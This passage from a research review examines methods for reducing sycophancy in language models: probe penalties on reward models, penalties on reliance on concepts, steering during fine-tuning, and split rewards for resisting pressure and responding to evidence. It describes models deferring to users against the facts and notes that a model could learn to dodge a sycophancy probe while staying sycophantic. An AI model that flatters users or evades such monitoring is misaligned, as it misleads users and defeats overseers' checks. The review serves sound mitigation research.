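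*A Few Bad Neurons* applies the same idea to individual neurons. It uses a sparse autoencoder to break activations into more interpretable features and trains a probe on those features to predict sycophancy. It then traces the probe's weights back to the neurons that contribute most and updates only those.

Even when most of a model is frozen, tuning the rest can change what the frozen weights compute. If tuned heads in layer 15 produce different outputs, every later layer receives different inputs, so a truth direction in layer 25 may shift even though no weight there has changed. Fitting a truth probe in the later layers before tuning and testing it again afterwards would show whether the direction had shifted.

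### Penalising a signal inside the model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model scores each reply, and the assistant learns to produce replies that score well. The reward model learns from human choices, so it may also learn to reward agreement. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe to find markers of sycophancy inside the reward model and penalised them. In outline,

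adjusted reward = original reward − λ × sycophancy score from the probe

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Optimising replies for the adjusted reward reduced sycophancy in several open models. The probe reads the reward model rather than the assistant, so this result leaves open how the assistant's own representations changed. An assistant might also learn to avoid whatever the probe detects while remaining sycophantic in other ways.

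Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, developed a later method that comes closer to changing only the override. They distinguish between expressing a concept and relying on it. A reward model may detect that a reply agrees with the user, for example, but should not prefer the reply for that reason. Their training penalises reliance:

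total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of (influence of the concept on the output)²

Suppose an activation has two components, agreement a and truth t, and a later step computes the score 3a + t. Training could reduce the coefficient of a from 3 to 0, so that the score depends only on t, while a probe could still detect a in the activation. Erasing a from the activation would also stop it from affecting the score, but a probe could then no longer detect it.

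During DPO, Fel and colleagues applied the penalty to the margin by which a model favours one reply over another. Their preference data as a whole made models sycophantic, although no single example was responsible. Changing only the data or the ordinary loss did not prevent this. Penalising reliance reduced sycophancy in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and preserved their general abilities.

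After training, a newly fitted linear probe could still detect sycophancy, which suggests that a model can keep a representation while relying on it less. The result does not show what happened to the representation of truth, or whether the representation of sycophancy moved. Fel and colleagues describe three ways training can make a probe fail: the concept shifts to another direction, disappears from the layer, or survives in a nonlinear form that a linear probe can't detect.

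Adding a sycophancy direction to a finished model can make it more sycophantic, but researchers can also add the direction during fine-tuning to reduce how much sycophancy the model learns. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while fine-tuning a model on sycophantic replies, then removes it afterwards. Because the added vector already pushes the model toward those replies, fine-tuning needs to change the weights less, and the model may end up less sycophantic than after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Subtracting the direction during training can have the opposite effect, because the weights must change more to compensate.

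### Rewarding resistance and responsiveness separately

A single penalty for agreement can teach a model to be stubborn. Mohsin and colleagues try to prevent this by splitting the reward into parts. Each question Q comes with two opposing sets of evidence, C and C′, and the user presses for one answer with a level of authority P, ranging from a student to a Nobel laureate. They define two properties of a good model:

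- pressure independence: reply given (P, C, Q) = reply given (no pressure, C, Q)
- evidence responsiveness: reply given (P, C, Q) ≠ reply given (P, C′, Q)

The equations refer to the probabilities of possible replies, not their exact wording. A model that always follows the user violates the first property. A model that gives the same answer regardless of the evidence satisfies the first property but violates the second.

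The first definition treats every statement of authority as pressure. That makes sense if the prompt already contains the relevant evidence. But an expert's opinion is often evidence too, and a model with perfect pressure independence would ignore an expert who gave no reasons.

Mohsin and colleagues first trained models to imitate replies they had given without pressure. They then used reinforcement learning that samples four replies to each prompt and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. Two parts of the reward favour replies that stay close to the model's unpressured answer to the same evidence and support it. A third favours siding with the evidence when it contradicts the user. A fourth penalises hedging and repeating the user's opinion. On mathematics and physics questions, a fifth part is meant to reward correctness. Most of the reward therefore encourages consistency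 with the model's own unpressured answer, even when that answer is wrong.

The best evidence for the method comes from SycophancyEval, whose prompts the models had not trained on. When a user suggested a wrong answer, sycophancy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points in all five models tested, for example from 71.5% to 55.0% in Llama-3.1-8B. More than half of the sycophantic answers remained in every model. On the researchers' own test, the average share of replies that kept the same position under pressure rose only from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on opinions. Llama-3.1-8B's answers to factual questions shifted slightly more with pressure than before, with the score rising from 0.0297 to 0.0312.

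The imitation stage had raised that score to 0.1432, a much worse result, although the training examples contained no pressure. Reinforcement learning then brought it back down. The increase fits the finding by Gupta and colleagues that ordinary assistant examples can make a model more deferential.

The evidence for responsiveness is less reliable. When Mohsin and colleagues tested their "context faithfulness" measure on artificial replies, those that always gave in to the user scored 0.75, while those that always resisted scored 0.001. Yet the researchers treat a higher score as better in their main results. In an appendix, they define the measure differently and say that a higher score means less sensitivity to the evidence. Llama's rise from 0.09 to 0.18 on this measure therefore can't show that the model became more responsive. The trained Llama model also has identical scores for facts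 and opinions on all four main measures, which may be an error in the table.

The study measures only the model's replies, so it doesn't show whether training changed how the model represents truth or weakened something that overrides that representation. Mohsin and colleagues propose that claims of authority draw the model's attention away from factual words, but the graph they cite for this shows how training changed the first word of the reply, not where the model's attention went.

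Separate rewards may not be enough if resistance and responsiveness depend on the same components, as the overlap found by Ma and colleagues suggests. They tested training methods as well as steering, and often found a trade-off between resistance and responsiveness even when they optimised for both. Training may therefore have to change how these components distinguish evidence from pressure, rather than just make them less active.
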